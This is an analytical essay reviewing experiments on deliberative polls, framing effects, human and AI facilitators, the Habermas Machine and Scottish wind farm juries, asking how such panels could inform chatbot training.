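A much smaller study, *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011), looked at what individual participants did after a one-day event in Boise in April 2009. Of the Idaho residents invited, 61 came. They rated five energy options from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly supportive) before and after the event, and 44 of them gave a telephone interview about eight months later. All the participants heard a presentation and a panel of experts, but only 31 joined a small-group discussion.

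Average support for nuclear power fell from 1.8 to 1.1 during the event and stayed lower. Among the 40 people who rated it again, the average was 1.2 both just after the event and eight months later. Support for renewable energy rose slightly and then returned to its starting level.

The average rating for nuclear power stayed steady, but only 40% of those people gave it the same rating both times. To separate real changes from small ones, Hall and colleagues counted the participants who switched sides, formed an opinion after being neutral, or became neutral. For nuclear power, 21% made one of these changes during the event and about 13% did in the months that followed. For fossil fuels, the figures were 29% and 39%. Overall, participants changed about as much after the event as during it, and the researchers found no sign that taking part had made their attitudes more stable.

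This is weak evidence about deliberation in general. The sample was very small, and about a third of the participants had studied or worked in energy or a related field. The analysis left out the control groups, and switching from a written survey to a telephone interview may have changed some answers.

The interviews suggest why people's views moved. One participant was installing a $15,000 solar power system at home. Another had seen solar panels along German motorways, under skies hardly brighter than Boise's, and concluded that renewable energy works. Others mentioned news stories and local disputes about power plants. The day in Boise was one of many influences, and for some people not a large one.

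Hall and colleagues also describe two earlier follow-ups with conflicting results. After a Danish deliberative poll on the euro, changes of opinion were larger three months later than straight after the event. After a public event about a proposed waste incinerator, opinions shifted strongly against it, but within nine months they had moved back towards their initial levels.

### Does reversion matter?

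Fishkin and colleagues expect opinions to revert after a deliberative poll, as memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media and hear one-sided accounts of the issues. They argue that this does not undermine the poll as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the issues are fresh and they have properly engaged with the competing arguments. The researchers accept that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will change society as a whole, but participants' opinions at the end of the weekend can still serve as a recommendation.

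If a participant supported restoring felons' voting rights after hearing both sides, then dropped the idea after forgetting one side's arguments, the first answer is the better guide to what an informed person would think. Similarly, a jury's verdict doesn't become less reliable because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later.

However, this argument holds only if forgetting and one-sided news changed people's minds. People can also change their minds because they learned something, as the man who saw the German solar panels did. They may have noticed a weakness in an argument that sounded convincing in a friendly room, or the facts may have changed. In those cases, a researcher who keeps the earlier answer is discarding a more considered one.

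Two findings from 2020 sit awkwardly with the idea that participants had merely forgotten what they learned. By July they knew more about which party controlled Congress than they had at the end of the weekend, so they had not stopped paying attention. (Knowing who runs the Senate is admittedly not the same as remembering the arguments about refugees.)

Policy views were more strongly linked to voting for Biden among participants than among controls. The extra strength was 1.08 when measured with the July scores, 0.92 with the scores from before the weekend, and 0.78 with those from the end of it. The July survey was closest to the election, so its scores would be expected to give the highest figure, and the differences between the three figures may partly be chance. Still, participants do not seem to have voted mainly on the opinions they held on the last day in Dallas.

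Researchers could test whether forgetting explains the reversion by giving half the participants the briefing materials again before the follow-up survey. Forgetting would be a good explanation if those people returned to their answers from the end of the weekend, but not if they reread the arguments and kept their newer opinions.

Even if forgetting explains all of the change in opinion, a follow-up of the same 523 people can't show whether a second sample would have agreed with them. A recommendation also has the strongest claim to be followed when people make it. A legislature that votes the following month is acting on what an informed sample currently thinks, but a law or a chatbot's training may remain in effect long after the participants have stopped agreeing with it.

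## Experiments on framing, with and without discussion

Before anyone speaks at a deliberative event, the organisers choose the question, the possible answers, the briefing material and the experts. Any of these choices could change the result. The wording of the question made a large difference in the survey about a hate group's rally, but the respondents never talked to each other, so the survey can't show whether discussion would have removed that difference.

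### What organisers decide in advance

The question determines what people think they are deciding. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be truthful, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a dataset of people's preferences about AI, finds that people have different ideas of what truthfulness means. It suggests asking about specific values and telling people about the trade-offs. For example, "Should the chatbot tell users facts that will upset them?" would probably get less support than "Should the chatbot be truthful?"

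Smaller changes of wording might matter too. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people rate how harmful some prompts were, including two pairs that meant the same thing in different words. The average rating differed by 17.7 points out of 100 across the two pairs, though only one difference was statistically significant. But they also report that only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. The two figures seem inconsistent, so this is weak evidence.

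The options limit which answers can win. If the imaginary company asks its 200 participants whether the chatbot should give an opinion on abortion or decline, a participant who wants the chatbot to ask users what they prefer has nothing to vote for. Stanford's online events typically have an agenda of three to six proposals, according to Goyal and colleagues, and OpenAI's participants ranked responses to prompts that had been selected in advance. On Polis, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, participants could write their own statements, but organisers supplied the starting ones.

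Participants learn from briefing material which facts and arguments are relevant. In a citizens' assembly, an advisory group usually oversees this material, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). A briefing on the abortion question could open with evidence that chatbots influence voters, or with complaints from users who found evasive answers useless, and then list the same arguments for and against in either case. Advisory groups can object to a slanted briefing, but they can't always stop it. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, notes that the committees for one well-known type of citizens' jury have 4 to 10 members with varied views and can only advise.

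The choice of experts affects which questions participants can get answered. (Citizens' juries, such as those on wind farms in Scotland, call these experts witnesses.) An engineer could tell the company's participants how reliably a model can be trained to decline, and a doctor could describe what patients ask about abortion and what happens when they get no answer. If the company invites only engineers, participants may spend the weekend discussing reliability.

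### Does conversation remove framing effects?

The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). They gave people one of two articles about campaign finance reform in the United States. One article focused on how limits on political money might restrict free speech, and the other on how they might reduce the influence of special interests. Some people then gave their opinions without discussion. Others first talked in small groups, where either everyone had read the same article or some had read one and some the other.

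Without discussion, people's opinions depended on which article they had read. This difference remained when they talked only with others who had read the same article, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both articles. Discussion seems to have removed the difference only when someone brought up the other way of seeing the issue. When Druckman and Nelson contacted participants again about ten days later, the difference in opinions between readers of the two articles had faded.

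Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, ran a similar test with pairs of logically equivalent descriptions. The best-known example involves a disease that threatens 600 people. In one version, a programme will save 200 of them for certain, and in the other, 400 will die for certain. The alternative is a gamble with a one-third chance that everyone lives. People tend to choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the numbers are the same. Discussion greatly reduced such effects when group members had seen different versions, and less so when they had all seen the same one. Reading the opposite description also reduced the effects, even without discussion.

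These results are encouraging for deliberation, but the groups at a deliberative poll are mixed in a different sense. Organisers assign people to rooms at random, so most rooms contain a range of political views, but everyone has read the same briefing and will answer the same survey. In terms of the organisers' framing, each room is like the groups in which everyone had read the same article. Participants may still bring other perspectives from their own lives, and a group that includes a nurse and a priest is likely to raise several views of abortion that the company never thought of.

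The ten-day result is also a problem for training, because organisers usually survey participants on the last day, when any effect of the briefing's framing is likely to be strongest. Some of the reversion after America in One Room might therefore have been a framing effect wearing off, although the same pattern would appear if participants had forgotten the arguments.

### Changing the order of the experts in Finland

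An online mini-public held in Finland in March 2021 provides a newer test, this time of the experts' influence. The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen residents, and 70 took part for the whole weekend. They discussed the government's Covid-19 restrictions with four experts. Two of these, a professor of public law and a sociologist, emphasised basic rights and the social costs of restrictions. The other two, an epidemiologist and a doctor who managed a city's pandemic response, emphasised the need for effective measures against the virus.

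The organisers divided participants into two sets of 35. One set heard the legal and social experts on Saturday and the health experts on Sunday, and the other heard them in the reverse order. Within each set, groups of six to eight people wrote questions with a facilitator's help, put them to the experts, and discussed the answers. Participants completed a survey when they signed up and another at the end of each day.

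The type of expert changed what participants discussed but had little effect on their opinions. Participants asked the legal and social experts about emergency powers and how the restrictions affected people's wellbeing, and asked the health experts about virus variants and how many people needed to be vaccinated. They also rated how acceptable they found five restrictions, such as closing schools, which gave each person a score out of 50. On Saturday, one set of participants heard the health experts and the other heard the legal and social experts, and on Sunday they swapped. Support rose 0.66 points more on Saturday, and 0.31 points more on Sunday, among those who heard the legal and social experts that day, but neither difference was statistically significant. If people had simply adopted the views of whoever they heard first, support should have risen more on Saturday among those who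 heard the health experts.

One change was in the expected direction. After hearing the health experts on Saturday, participants became more likely to say that the government should give clear orders instead of recommendations. They moved back on Sunday after hearing the other pair. This resembles the result in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, where hearing a second perspective cancelled the effect of the first.

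The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Scores in the first survey had a standard deviation of 11.46. If a person's scores in two surveys had a correlation of 0.8 (an assumption, but a plausible one), the standard error of the difference between the two sets would be

$$11.46 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{35}} \approx 1.7$$

so only a difference of about 3.4 points or more would have been statistically significant. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 64% in the highest education category compared with 23% of the population, which may have made them more willing to question experts.

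The format probably helped as well, since there were no lectures or briefing booklets and participants decided what to ask. Everyone had also heard all four experts by Sunday evening, so the final survey shows only that the order made little difference. It doesn't show whether leaving out the lawyer and the sociologist would have changed the result.

### Do deliberative polls lean in one direction?

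If organisers regularly slanted their materials, opinions might move in the same political direction at event after event. Critics on both sides of politics have suspected such slanting. The legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that many advocates of deliberation really want to change particular policies, and described a "power grab by the articulate class". From the left, the economist Dean Baker dismissed a series of forums on the US budget in 2010 as propaganda, citing the discussion materials and a conservative funder.

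Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for such a pattern in deliberative polls from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. They collected 65 survey statements on which participants' answers had changed significantly. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated each statement on how liberal or conservative it was and on four other values. The researchers then tested whether these ratings predicted the change in support. A rise from 36% to 51%, for example, counted as +15.

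| Value that the statement favoured | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberal over conservative | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitan over nationalist | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian over hierarchical | 0.17 |
| Collectivist over individualist | 0.11 |
| Environmental and long-term sustainability | −0.13 |

The correlation with liberalism was almost zero, at 0.02. With only 65 statements, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.26, so the result rules out a strong lean to the left or right but not a modest one. Gastil and colleagues also found hints that participants moved in a liberal direction on factual statements and a conservative direction on policies. Neither result was statistically significant, but if both were real, they would partly cancel out in the overall result.

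Only the cosmopolitan lean passed the usual 5% threshold, using a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. It would explain about 4% of the variation in how much support changed. If the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one such result even if none of the leans were real (1 − 0.95⁵). The p-value reported for collectivism, 0.09, is too low for a correlation of 0.11 with 65 statements, which should give about 0.19.

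The sample has other problems. Stanford had published only the items that changed significantly, and leaving out those that barely moved tends to make a correlation look stronger. Several statements could also come from one event, with the same participants and briefing, so the 65 statements are not independent evidence. Deliberation also doesn't always move people in a cosmopolitan direction. In an online experiment in Germany, people who engaged with arguments for and against voting rights for foreign residents ended up slightly less supportive of those rights than a control group.

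Correlations were strongest for the 25 statements about facts, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. One of these statements was that free trade creates jobs because it lets a country sell more abroad.

### Bias or information?

Suppose that agreement with the statement about free trade rises at every event. The briefings may have contained good evidence about exports that was new to some participants and changed their minds. Or economists who favour trade may have written the briefings and said little about the towns that lost factories. In both cases, participants found the briefings convincing and moved in the same direction, so surveys taken before and after the event would show the same change.

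Deliberation itself could also push survey answers in one direction, even with perfect briefing materials. Gastil and colleagues suggest that when organisers ask participants to look for the common good and treat each other as equals, they may bring collectivist and egalitarian ideas to mind just before participants fill in the survey.

Organisers could separate these explanations by giving different groups briefings written by different people. If agreement rose only when supporters of free trade wrote the briefing, the materials would be the likely cause. If it also rose when sceptics wrote it, the evidence itself would be a better explanation, although both sets of writers could have overlooked the same things. Other groups could discuss trade without a briefing, to show how much the discussion contributes.

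An average lean near zero across events wouldn't prove that any particular event was fair, because organisers in one city might slant their briefing to the left and organisers in another to the right. A company that runs only one panel would still have to worry about its own briefing.

### What participants can and cannot correct

Participants can often respond to a slanted argument or a loaded word because they can see it. If the briefing says a chatbot "manipulates" voters, someone can ask for the evidence or suggest "informs" instead. They can also challenge an expert who works for the company behind the chatbot. Members of the mixed groups in Druckman's experiments could see the framing because someone in the group had read the other version.

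Participants find it harder to object to a way of framing the issue when it has been left out. Barisione distinguishes a counterargument, which gives a different answer to the organisers' question, from a counterframe, which defines the issue differently. If the question is "How should a chatbot avoid influencing people's views on abortion?", one side can argue for declining and the other for a balanced summary, but both accept that influence is the problem. A counterframe would be that some users have no doctor to ask, so the real problem is access to information. Barisione argues that organisers should include competing frames and give participants a real chance to redefine the issue.

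Some people can reframe an issue without help. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, found that students with more practice in deliberation were better at this than a control group. But most members of a mini-public have had no such practice. Organisers may not notice how they have framed the issue either. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, drawing on experience of running such an event, observes that organisers make some framing decisions less consciously than others.

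Participants who notice a missing option also need a way to choose it. Even if all 200 participants in a deliberative poll agreed that the chatbot should first ask users what they want, the final survey would still record only how many preferred that it give an opinion and how many preferred that it decline. Members of a citizens' assembly write the recommendations themselves, so they are more likely to correct the omission, provided that the subject falls within the task they were given.

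Asking people to evaluate a proposal clause by clause may also make them more likely to support it. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants said whether they supported a policy for AI assistants, evaluated each clause, and then said whether they supported the whole policy. Support rose every time. The researchers see this as basic evidence that people deliberated, and participants may well have understood the policy better by the end. But they may also have found it hard to reject a policy after approving a series of reasonable clauses, and judging those clauses would not have shown them what the policy left out.

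## Experiments on human and AI facilitators

Every group at a deliberative event gets the same briefing, but each usually has its own facilitator, who decides when to move on and whom to bring into the conversation, and may also sum up what people have said. Organisers normally tell facilitators to stay neutral. Researchers have tested what happens when a facilitator takes a side, and when software replaces the facilitator.

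### Students choosing their own coursework

In autumn 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University voted on their own coursework and exams, and the results were binding on the whole class. The students didn't know that the vote was also an experiment, which Spada and Vreeland (2013) describe in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*

The students recorded their preferences, then met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as facilitator. They discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. Some facilitators read out neutral statements. Others read three short arguments for one option, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. One argument was that three short papers would need three different ideas, and that finding ideas was the hardest part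 of the assignment.

Most students wanted to write three short papers instead of one short paper and one long one. The table shows how many preferred the option with the long paper.

| Facilitator | Before the discussion | In the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 41 (20%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Argued for three short papers | 4 of 34 (12%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Argued for the long paper | 4 of 32 (13%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |

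Support for the long paper was 20.5 points higher in groups whose facilitator argued for it than in groups with a neutral facilitator (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 41 points). Students whose facilitator argued for the long paper had initially been slightly less keen on it, and after adjusting for this, Spada and Vreeland estimate the effect at 23 points. In the exam discussion, 94% voted for the popular option under a neutral facilitator and 74% under one who argued against it.

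These estimates treat the students as independent, but members of the same discussion group are not. Any allowance for this would widen the first interval enough to include zero. The adjusted estimate of 23 points is less sensitive to this correlation. Groups averaged 4.5 students, so a correlation of $\rho$ between members' votes multiplies the variance by $1 + 3.5\rho$, and the estimate would stay statistically significant until $\rho$ reached about 0.5.

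The option of three short papers won 83% of the vote with neutral facilitators and 62.5% with facilitators who argued against it. A company that followed the majority would have reached the same decision in both cases, but a citizens' assembly with a 75% threshold would have passed the option only with neutral facilitators.

Even a neutral rule about taking turns may have affected the results. In some groups, chosen at random, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. Support for the long paper was 17 points higher in those groups, nearly as large an effect as a biased facilitator had. One explanation is that the rule gave students with the less popular view a better hearing. The rule also seemed to help the less popular option in the exam discussion, but by only 8 points, which could easily be chance.

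The experiment can't separate the effect of the facilitators' arguments from the effect of their status. Some students may have changed their vote because the point about needing three ideas was a good one, and would have done the same if a classmate had made it. Others may have deferred to a graduate student, although none of the facilitators had taught or graded anyone in their group. Even if the arguments alone persuaded the students, the result depended on which facilitator a group happened to get, because each facilitator gave arguments for only one side.

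Spada and Vreeland expect larger effects outside the classroom, where facilitators don't have to follow a script. One of them attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw facilitators warn participants that if they criticised the government, their projects would get no city money. They also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between facilitators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' answers. But they cite another experiment that found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active and passive facilitators, as long as the facilitators kept their opinions to themselves. Professional facilitators who stay neutral, as at a deliberative poll, probably have much less influence than the ones at Yale.

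Assigning facilitators to rooms at random, as the organisers did in São Tomé, can limit the effect of facilitators' biases, because the biases then partly cancel out.

### Human and automated facilitators in Finland

Software could remove the differences between facilitators. In November 2023, 671 randomly selected Finns took part in a deliberative poll on four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about fuel costs. According to the organisers' official report (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), a lottery assigned 200 to meet at a Helsinki hotel and 234 to meet by video, and the same team of trained facilitators ran both. The other 237 used Stanford's automated online platform. All participants received the same briefing materials, worked in groups of about ten and put questions to experts.

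Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, presented preliminary averages for each format in slides titled *Demokratiateemaryhmä*.

| Proposal | Online, automated | Online, human | In person, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis with age limits | 4.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.6 |
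| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 to 7.1 | 7.3 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 5.2 |
| Abolish the annual tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 5.0 | 6.0 to 4.2 |

Opinion moved in the same direction in all three formats on all four proposals, as the researchers had predicted. In a later summary of the results, *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund conclude that the format slightly changed how far opinion moved but did not affect the outcomes overall.

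That conclusion fits the drug proposals better than the fuel ones. Support for keeping fuel prices reasonable fell by 1.8 points in person and by only 0.4 with the automated facilitator. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points and that changes within a room have a correlation of 0.05 (both are assumptions). The standard error of the difference is then

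$$3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{237}+\frac{1}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.35$$

so a difference of about 0.7 points would be statistically significant. The gap was 1.4 points on fuel prices and 1.1 on the diesel tax, but at most 0.3 on the drug proposals.

A parliament that followed the average would have received opposite advice on diesel from the two formats. At the end, participants in the automated groups still leaned towards abolishing the tax, with an average of 5.5, while those in the hotel had come to oppose abolition, with an average of 4.2.

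The automated facilitator may not explain the gap in movement. People at the hotel also ate together and talked between sessions, so the human-led video meetings are a fairer comparison. Compared with those meetings, the gap shrinks to 1.0 point on fuel prices and 0.5 on diesel, and only the fuel-price gap would be significant on the same assumptions. Even these two formats used different video software.

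Jäske notes that fuel taxation was a technical subject and harder to discuss than drugs, so a human may have helped more with it. Participants in the automated groups gave the lowest ratings for how well people justified their opinions and for whether they felt heard. They also learned somewhat less, with their average score on a factual quiz rising from 31% to 51%, compared with 32% to 58% in the human-led video meetings. Still, 83% of them were very or fairly satisfied with the event, compared with 93% in the human-led video meetings and 95% at the hotel.

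Herne, quoted by Lovio in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, finds the results promising because automated discussions cost considerably less. Lower costs would also let organisers run more discussions, including repeat panels to check whether a result holds.

### AI facilitators and real charity money

The Finnish software managed the conversation but didn't contribute to it. A language model can also ask questions, summarise and suggest compromises, which gives it more ways to influence a group. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such facilitators in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026).

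In the experiment, 879 people worked in groups of three to divide real donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. In each of three rounds, each participant saw three charities and privately split a budget among them. The group then discussed the split in a text chat for five minutes, and each member privately split the budget again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

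The first study, with 204 people, compared three small commercial models as facilitators. The second, with 675, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. In one, it mainly summarised. In the other, it followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, the group agreed without giving reasons. Each group in the second study also had one round with no facilitator.

Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

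$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the three members' splits and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that all three chose the same split. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. There was little room for them to do so, since the typical group scored 91 out of 100 on a rescaled version of the measure after its first discussion.

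But facilitators did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget when the facilitator followed the principles than when there was no facilitator, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. The average charity in a round gets a third of the budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. The measure of agreement can't detect this kind of change, because three people who each give a charity 34.5% instead of 40% still agree perfectly.

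The transcripts suggest that this happened because facilitators often repeated the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones. A number that one person had typed in passing then reappeared in a summary and became a starting point for everyone else. Nobody had told the model to favour or oppose any charity.

The researchers were not originally looking for these shifts, and they made many comparisons, with 18 possible differences across nine charities and two facilitators. But both reported shifts had p-values below 0.001, so they are hard to explain as the largest of many chance differences. A bigger concern is that the test may have counted the three members of each group separately. Members mostly agree after a discussion, so together they provide little more information than one person. A result that only just reached p = 0.001 with every member counted would no longer be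 significant if each group counted once.

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the three people did not contribute messages more evenly, and their average ratings of how heard they felt were no higher. In the first study, Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 116. A company that judged a facilitator by participants' satisfaction would have missed that donations shifted and that people contributed no more evenly.

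The discussions were typed and lasted only five minutes, so the results may not hold for a weekend of discussion. With a day to discuss the Global Fund for Women, people might have noticed an odd proposal and rejected it, or the facilitator might have kept repeating it. The experiment also had no human facilitator for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI steers groups more than human facilitators do.

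An AI facilitator does differ from human ones in how its errors add up. Suppose that the imaginary company divides its 200 participants into 20 rooms, and that each human facilitator unintentionally pushes support for declining up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 different facilitators, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the error in the overall figure has a standard deviation of

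$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

If one AI model facilitates every room and has a bias of 10 points, the overall figure is wrong by 10 points. A second panel with the same model would be wrong by the same amount, so the two panels would agree closely and the result would look stable. To find the bias, the company would have to use several models, or humans in some of the rooms.

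### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Google DeepMind researchers built it to find common ground between people who disagree, and it writes a statement on the group's behalf. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported experiments with it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*.

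The participants, usually five to a group, don't talk to each other. Each reads a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model uses all the paragraphs to write candidate group statements, each meant to express what the members have in common.

A second model then predicts how much each participant would like each candidate, based on that person's paragraph. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings. It gives a score $s$ to each statement for each person, and the probability that person $i$ prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$ is

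$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ia}-s_{ib})}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. Sorting the scores gives a predicted ranking for each person.

The system uses these rankings as ballots in a simulated election and counts them with the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats every other statement head to head always wins. The method also has a rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose five people are considering the chatbot question, and the candidate statements are "decline to give an opinion", "give a balanced summary" and "ask what the user wants".

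| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decline | Ask | Summary |
| 2 | Summary | Ask | Decline |
| 1 | Ask | Decline | Summary |

"Ask" beats both "decline" and "summary" by three votes to two, so it wins. But only one person ranked it first, so it would have come last if the system had counted only first choices. The counting rule therefore affects which statement the group sees, even when everyone's opinions stay the same.

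Participants then rank the leading candidates themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these to generate and select revised statements in the same way. After ranking the revised versions, participants choose between the best of them and the original winner. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

### What the experiments found

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's version. The human mediators were participants with no training in the role, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with a professional mediator.

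Groups were also less divided after using the Habermas Machine, whereas people who only read each other's opinions did not converge. Groups with a human mediator converged about as much as those using the machine. The convergence may therefore come from writing and criticising a joint statement, whether a person or a machine drafts it.

The team repeated the exercise with a sample chosen to resemble the UK population. Its later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that different groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. This is encouraging evidence of stability across panels, since separate groups seem to have found the same arguments persuasive. But all the groups had the same AI mediator, and a slight bias in its statements would produce the same pattern. Testing groups with different AI mediators would help distinguish between these explanations.

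The essay reports that the first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after participants' criticisms gave minorities more than their share. For example, if three people in a group want the chatbot to decline and two don't, the two would have more than 40% of the influence on the final text. Someone who wants a statement that everybody can accept has good reason to accommodate the people who object most. But the extra weight distorts the picture for a developer who wants to know what the public thinks, so the developer would also need the vote count.

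The researchers measured this balance by converting opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checking which opinions each statement was closest to. A statement can resemble a minority's wording without including any of the minority's views, so the measure shows only roughly whether minorities got what they wanted.

### The critics and the team's later essay

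*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus.

This objection matters for AI training. Suppose that when a user asks for an opinion on abortion, 62% of a panel want the chatbot to decline and 38% want it to answer. A mediator that looks for common ground might propose that "the chatbot should treat users with respect and be fair to all sides". Nearly everyone would endorse this statement, and a second panel probably would too, so it would be very stable. But the developer still wouldn't know whether the chatbot should answer the question. Participants rated the real statements highly for clarity, which is some evidence that the statements were not this empty, though the participants were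 comparing them with the work of amateurs.

Another critic, Palomo Hernández (2025), points out that the designers make value judgments when they choose what the system should optimise, which data to train it on and how to combine people's preferences. In the three-way election above, for example, counting only first choices would have eliminated the winner. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that treating political disagreement as a technical problem weakens politics and the organisations that normally represent people.

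It is also unclear how much deliberation takes place. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system gives participants no information and assumes they are already informed. They have no briefing or experts, and they respond to the mediator's text instead of to one another, so they can read a fair summary of other people's views without meeting them. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM website, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

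The team partly accepts this in its essay. It treats the mediator as one tool within a larger process, in which other people or systems gather opinions and run live discussions. It argues that making value judgments through an explicit counting rule is an advantage because people can inspect the rule and change it, for instance to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system was tried with several rules, from one that counted everyone's satisfaction equally to one that considered only the least satisfied person. A human mediator also has to decide how much weight to give a lone objector, and usually does so without stating a rule.

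This answer works well for the counting, but less well for the predictions that come before it. The essay acknowledges that the second model may misread some people more often than others, especially those who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. One mistake can change the result. If the model in the example wrongly predicted that the fifth person prefers "decline" to "ask", "decline" would beat both other options by three votes to two and win the simulated election.

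The team suggests accounting for the model's uncertainty and using counting methods whose results a few errors can't easily change, but concedes that neither would fully remove a bias in the predictions. Participants can correct some mistakes when they rank the leading statements and write criticisms. They can't choose a statement that the simulated election has already eliminated, although a critic could ask to restore its main idea.

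### Changing opinions and changing the text

The Yale facilitators changed how students voted. A facilitator can also change the written record of people's opinions without changing the opinions themselves. Suppose again that 62% of the company's panel want the chatbot to decline. A facilitator could summarize this as "participants felt that the chatbot should not give its opinion" or as "most participants wanted the chatbot to decline, but more than a third wanted it to answer". A developer could easily turn the first summary into a hard rule and the second into a default.

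Language models make this kind of error when they summarise public input. Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views and can change with the order in which the model receives people's contributions. That order has nothing to do with what people believe, so a summary that depends on it is a clear failure of stability in translation. The under-representation of minority views is the opposite of what happened in the Habermas Machine's revised statements, so a developer can't assume that AI-written text is always biased in the same direction or correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment.

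How much a poor summary matters depends on what the organisers use as the result. It doesn't directly alter the percentages from a deliberative poll, and members of a citizens' assembly can vote down wording that misstates their view. The danger is greatest when a company collects thousands of comments, asks a model to condense them into principles and never shows the principles to the commenters.

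The two kinds of influence can also combine. In the charity experiment, facilitators began by restating what someone had written, and participants then seem to have moved towards the restated numbers. A slanted summary can change only the record if it comes after the final vote, but in the middle of a discussion it can also change opinions.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways for one person in a divisive online conversation to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their positions on policy did not change. A similar assistant might make a panel more pleasant and open without affecting its verdict, although people who are willing to listen for a whole weekend may eventually be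 persuaded.

Errors in the text are much easier to test for than a facilitator's effect on opinions. The company could keep its participants' comments, shuffle them and have several models summarise them a hundred times. It could compare the summaries with each other and with the private votes without bringing anyone back. To find out whether a facilitator changed opinions, it would have to assign different facilitators to rooms at random before the event began. Once everyone has spent the weekend with the same facilitator, the private votes include that facilitator's influence, and the company has nothing to compare them with.

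## The Scottish wind farm juries and the choice of participants

Two panels with the same briefing and facilitators can reach different results because their members differ. Researchers in Scotland came close to testing this over the winter of 2013–14, when they gave citizens' juries in three towns the same task. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) describes how the juries worked and what they recommended. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) analyses how the jurors' opinions changed.

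### Recruiting the jurors

The organisers chose towns with different experience of wind farms. Aberfeldy had a large one within 10 km, Helensburgh had a small one proposed 2 km away, and Coldstream had none built or planned nearby. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, to agree on principles for deciding about wind farm development in Scotland.

Recruiters from the polling company Ipsos MORI knocked on doors and stopped people in the street, with target quotas for gender, age and income. They said only that the event was about environmental issues, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on wind farms. Their questionnaire also asked about wind farms, to help them find a mix of opinions. Jurors received £170 for the two days. Of the 65 people recruited, 49 turned up and 47 finished.

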